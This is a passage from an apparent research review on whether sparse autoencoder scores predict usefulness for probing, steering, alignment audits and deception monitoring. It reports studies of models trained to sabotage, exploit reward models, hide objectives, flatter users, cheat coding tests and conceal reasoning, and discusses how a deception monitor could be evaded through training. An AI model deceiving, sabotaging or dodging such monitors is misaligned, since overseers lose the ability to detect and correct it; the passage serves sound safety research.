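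XOR has only four inputs, so swapping one variable between inputs gives 16 combinations to test. A richer task would allow many more tests that could rule out competing explanations, but a larger network would also have many more of those explanations. The result shows that passing these tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show that large language models have equally many.

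Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

### Putting error bars on intervention tests

Researchers can run only a sample of the possible interventions, and they often watch the results as they come in. If they stop when the score looks good, the usual confidence interval is too optimistic. Asiaee proposes Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) to correct for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. CIF then estimates the average score over all those inputs and interventions.

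If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

average ± √(ln 40 / 2n)

for n tests, so a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests. CIF uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results. One version also takes advantage of low variation between tests, which greatly reduces the number required. The researcher can even concentrate on likely failures, as long as the calculation reweights the results to match the original population.

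Asiaee applied this to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The score measured how much of the model's correct behaviour returned when the experimenter restored a circuit's original activations during a run on an altered prompt. For a circuit of 13 attention heads (the units that make up the attention layers), 102 tests were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. But a circuit of three heads passed the same threshold after 110 tests, so the guarantee couldn't show which circuit better described the mechanism.

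The result also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping half of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped some of their values between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time, but agreement fell to 69% when the chance was 50%.

CIF would make results such as the 0.72 correlation from 20 prompts easier to judge if researchers first turned them into suitable scores. But it certifies averages, which can hide rare failures. Asiaee says that CIF can't establish whether a metric captures the true mechanism or whether the proposed explanation has the right causal structure.

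## Do good scores predict success in alignment work?

An SAE may be useful without describing a network perfectly. How faithful it needs to be depends on the task, and researchers have tested SAEs on several practical ones.

### What each use needs

An auditor looking for unknown problems needs ideas about what to check. If a latent makes the auditor suspect that a model flatters its users, the auditor can test this by talking to the model, so the latent only has to be suggestive. A false lead wastes some time, and the SAE can be useful even if it misses most problems.

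Monitoring for a known problem is more demanding. A latent has to be active in nearly all cases of the problem, including cases unlike the ones developers had when they chose it, and inactive almost everywhere else. It doesn't have to cause the problem, because a reliable by-product would also give a warning.

To change a model's behaviour, a developer needs a latent whose direction has the intended effect and few other effects. The developer decides when to add that direction, so it matters much less whether the latent is active at the right times.

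SAEs are hardest to use for arguing that a model lacks a harmful property. The SAE must have latents for that property, the auditor's tests must include a situation that activates them, and the auditor must recognise those latents. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden goal, and a search with an SAE would reveal the goal half the time if it existed and never raise a false alarm. Finding the goal would be very important, but if the search finds nothing, the chance falls only from 10% to about 5%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the search would have to catch more than 99% of such goals.

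Current scores can't support a claim like that, because they average over ordinary text. In a 2026 auditing exercise, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when used inside Anthropic but generally not elsewhere. An SAE could lack every latent involved in the sabotage with almost no drop in its average scores. The case was also fairly easy, because Anthropic had not trained the models to hide what they were doing.

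### Detecting something known

A probe is a classifier that detects something from a model's activations, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when they use an SAE's latents instead of the original activation. An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe with few training examples can easily learn accidental patterns. If latents stand for meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less prone to this.

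They collected 113 datasets, including one on whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations.

Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes made the average result slightly worse.

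SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement with very few training examples or very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on the original activations, an SAE probe did worse on average when some of the training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

When SAE probes could use every token in a text instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. This apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with a standard probe that could also use every token, and the share fell to 8.7%.

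These comparisons are between SAEs and other methods, so they don't show whether SAEs with better scores make better probes. Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that newer SAE designs had better reconstruction and spliced-in loss at the same sparsity, but that any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant. The scores may still predict probing performance when L0 varies, because Gemma Scope SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, and a higher L0 usually improves reconstruction too.

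### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reported similar problems with a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on different datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some test prompts only looked harmful. For instance, a prompt might just ask the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

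The team measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new kinds. Probes that used a single latent did much worse. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

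Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the SAE had lost relevant information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on unseen prompts of the familiar kinds and by 0.048 on the new kinds. On the new kinds, the probe on the reconstructions ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. So an SAE can lose information that hardly matters on familiar text but matters a great deal on unfamiliar text.

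The result is harder to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. The SAE may have missed the model's variable for harmful intent. Or the model may have no such variable, in which case the linear probe found a useful mixture of many others. An SAE could then describe the model correctly and still perform worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues consider both explanations but can't tell which is correct.

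SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks was very good at separating harmful from harmless training prompts, and the team found that only the harmless prompts included questions. They fixed this before training the probes, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from the correction too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other datasets without using an SAE, partly by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

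Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority because of their own experiment, several other teams' negative results, and known defects such as absorption. They don't think SAEs are useless, but they doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability and suspect that the field has invested too much in them. They recommend that future work focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

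They also criticise the usual average of automatic interpretation scores for counting every latent equally. Suppose 99% of an SAE's latents respond to specific word pairs and score 0.9, while the other 1% score 0.2. The usual average is 0.89. But if the low-scoring latents make up 98% of those active on a typical token, an auditor will mostly see latents that are hard to understand. Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives an average of 0.21. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

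### Changing what a model does

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, in order to change its output. To steer with an SAE, researchers usually add a latent's direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ones on 500 concepts taken from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

A language model gave each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

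| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

To compute a difference in means, the researcher averages the activations for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. This very simple method beat SAEs on both tests.

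The last two rows matter most for judging how useful the scores are. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. Detection depends on the encoder, while steering depends on the decoder.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. It also requires no understanding of the model's internals, so the SAEs' worse results don't show that their latents are wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic descriptions, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

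Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results with different labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by comparing how often each latent was active on posts with and without the tag, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several sites, but it still didn't match prompting.

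The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas the LoRA score came from AxBench's fixed list. More interestingly, they found that latents whose activity closely matched a human label tended to have the corresponding effect when amplified. They normally also checked each latent's effect on the output when selecting latents, but leaving this check out made only a modest difference. A careful test of what a latent responds to may therefore provide some evidence about its effects, even if the usual automatic descriptions don't.

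### Does the interpretation score predict steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues directly tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of L0. They computed SAEBench's automatic interpretation score and AxBench's steering score for each SAE, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

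Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretation and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order on both scores, minus the share that are in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the better interpretation score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

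So the score has some predictive value, but not much, and even this may overstate how much we can learn from it about the latents. Wang and colleagues took the concepts for the steering test from latents they had already scored for interpretability. If a latent's description is poor, a language model will predict the latent's activity badly, and the judge will look for the wrong concept in the steered text. Poor descriptions could therefore lower both the interpretability score and the steering score even if the SAEs themselves did not differ.

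The correlation also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520. Each correlation comes from only 15 SAEs across three language models, so differences between the models may contribute to it.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the latents that produced large changes in either direction as candidates. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because for each SAE they tried several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best.

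Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappeared after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069 and an interval that included zero. But they correlated the interpretation score with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score after selection, and the two correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.36 and another's from 0.10 to 0.20. The first improves by 80% and the second by 100%, but the first is still much better at steering. If the first also had the better interpretation score, that score would be positively related to steering after selection and negatively related to the improvement.

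The interpretation score was also an average over a sample of latents from the whole SAE, not over the selected latents. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE's average score poorly predicts how much selection will help, but it doesn't show whether, among latents that steer well, the interpretable ones are better than the others.

### Discovering something unknown

People who still favour SAEs can argue that probing and steering are the wrong tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have mostly failed at tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent, for instance, already knows what to look for and can train a probe on examples. SAEs have done well when the task was to discover unknown concepts, such as which ones predict whether readers will click on a headline,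 or which ones a language model represents while doing addition.

This distinction is sensible and explains some of the negative results. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on that activation has an advantage. But that advantage doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidates.

Latents can be useful for discovery without being faithful to the language model. A latent can help predict which headlines people click on because it tracks something in the text, even if the model never uses it. A researcher can test the resulting hypothesis on new headlines without using the model. Finding out which concepts a model uses for addition does require faithful latents, and the evidence for their faithfulness comes from interventions rather than from how useful the latents are.

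Alignment audits are a better test, because the hidden problem is in the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are systems that score a model's responses during training. The model also picked up behaviours that it had learned reward models score highly, even though it was never rewarded for them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective using techniques that included SAEs.

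The result shows that SAEs can be part of a successful audit, but not how much they contributed, since the teams also used other techniques. Anthropic later reported a similar experiment with an open Llama model. Simple methods that used only the model's outputs failed to find its hidden objective, while a latent related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the reward models' errors. That latent looks like a useful clue, but nobody ran an audit, and the researchers weren't sure it would have helped auditors.

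### A larger test of auditing tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran enough audits to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

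The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. It didn't need access to activations. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of model.

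SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. When auditing the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, the agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents related to regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. This is how discovery is supposed to work, with a rough clue followed by a direct test. But three other tools each led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

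In another case, the agent missed a clue from the SAE. The model was cheating at programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the known tests. Latents about the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. An audit can therefore fail even when an SAE provides relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with other tools, though a stronger agent than Haiku might do better.

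AuditBench is some evidence against the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknowns, since the agent didn't know what it was looking for. But the test may have been hard on SAEs, because the tool showed latents for only 50 general prompts, which might not have activated any latents relevant to a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which should make auditing easier.

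None of these audits compared SAEs with different scores, so they can't show whether better reconstruction or a higher interpretation score would help an auditor find more problems. Someone could test this by changing the SAE while keeping the models and the agent the same.

### Is success on tasks enough?

The negative results have sharpened a disagreement about what should count as progress. Kantamneni and Engels think researchers learn whether their techniques work mainly through practical applications. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already let people do something new. They also doubt that researchers need to find a model's true variables, or that such variables necessarily exist. A good approximation might be enough to detect a model that behaves well during training while hiding different aims.

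The opposing argument is that only a true account of the mechanism would justify predictions about situations nobody has tested, including the failures people fear most. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests, such as searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, are not robust to models that conceal their aims. Developers also can't build a test set from failures nobody has seen. A linear probe can reach an AUC of 0.999 on harmful requests because there are thousands of examples to train and test it on, but there is no comparable collection of real models secretly planning to act against their developers.

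Task results are seriously limited as evidence because results on easier models may not hold for harder ones. In AuditBench, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points, so a developer who had tested only the easier models would have been too confident in the tools.

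But the argument for studying mechanisms is not a reason to trust today's scores. Variance explained, spliced-in loss and automatic interpretation scores also come from samples of familiar text. Testing an account of a mechanism requires evidence that could refute the account if it were false, such as the results of interventions that it predicts in advance. An account good enough to guide decisions should also help on at least some tasks with known answers.

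A method's success at a task is stronger evidence against the claim that it is useless than its failure is against the explanation it gives. Kantamneni and Engels acknowledge that many scientific advances took years to become useful, so they think it is reasonable to keep working on a promising new approach. They distinguish this from believing that current SAEs already work well. That distinction seems right, and it means that anyone who wants to rely on an SAE now needs to provide evidence for that particular use.

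### "This latent will warn us when the model deceives"

Under Kane's method, a developer who wants to make this claim about a latent labelled "deception" needs an argument with at least five inferences.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | Metric usually offered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is right | The latent is active when the model knowingly misleads someone, and inactive when it makes an honest mistake or discusses lying | Automatic interpretation score | Ordinary test passages rarely separate these cases |
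| The latent catches nearly all deception | Tests on kinds of deception that nobody used to choose the latent | Sparse probing accuracy or variance explained | High averages can hide systematic misses, including those caused by absorption |
| False alarms are rare enough | The false-alarm rate on a large sample of honest replies | A score from equal numbers of active and inactive passages | The sample is too small to measure a very low rate |
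| The model needs what the latent represents in order to deceive | Ablating the latent prevents deception and leaves other abilities intact | Steering score | Amplifying a latent shows what it can cause, not what the model normally uses |
| The warning will keep working | Tests on differently trained models, in realistic use and after every update | Usually none | A result from one model may not carry over to the next |

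A latent's description can seem well supported before anyone has tested it properly. O'Neill and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well a description predicts when a latent is active. In that sense, a description could be faithful if it predicted activity on stories about liars, even if the latent stayed inactive when the model itself lied.

In a more realistic example, Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions and to write plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They examined it with cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model. Two latents were active on every prompt they tested but never in the original model.

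The two latents may not be reliable warning signals, because the training also changed the format of the model's answers, and the transcoders could not separate this harmless change from the use of hints. About a tenth of the total change was specific to hints. The obvious check is whether the latents stay inactive when the altered model answers without a hint. If they activate, they can show that someone has retrained the model but not that it is concealing something.

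The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how many warnings people can investigate. Suppose a model writes a million replies a day, 100 of them are deceptive, and staff can review 1,000. If the latent catches all 100, staff can handle at most 900 false alarms, or about 0.09% of honest replies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this, the developer would need to test over 3,300 randomly chosen honest replies without a false alarm.

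A warning doesn't strictly require the causal inference. A latent that responds to evasive wording might work well as long as the model's deception is evasively worded, but it would fail if the model learned to lie plainly. The developer could accidentally cause this by penalising the model in training whenever the latent was active, since the model could avoid the penalty by changing its wording and still deceive people. Evidence that deception depends on what the latent represents makes this kind of failure less likely, but further training could still produce a way to deceive that doesn't depend on it.

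A latent that passed all these tests would also have to beat a linear probe trained on the same examples. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes did better than latents on deceptive behaviour.
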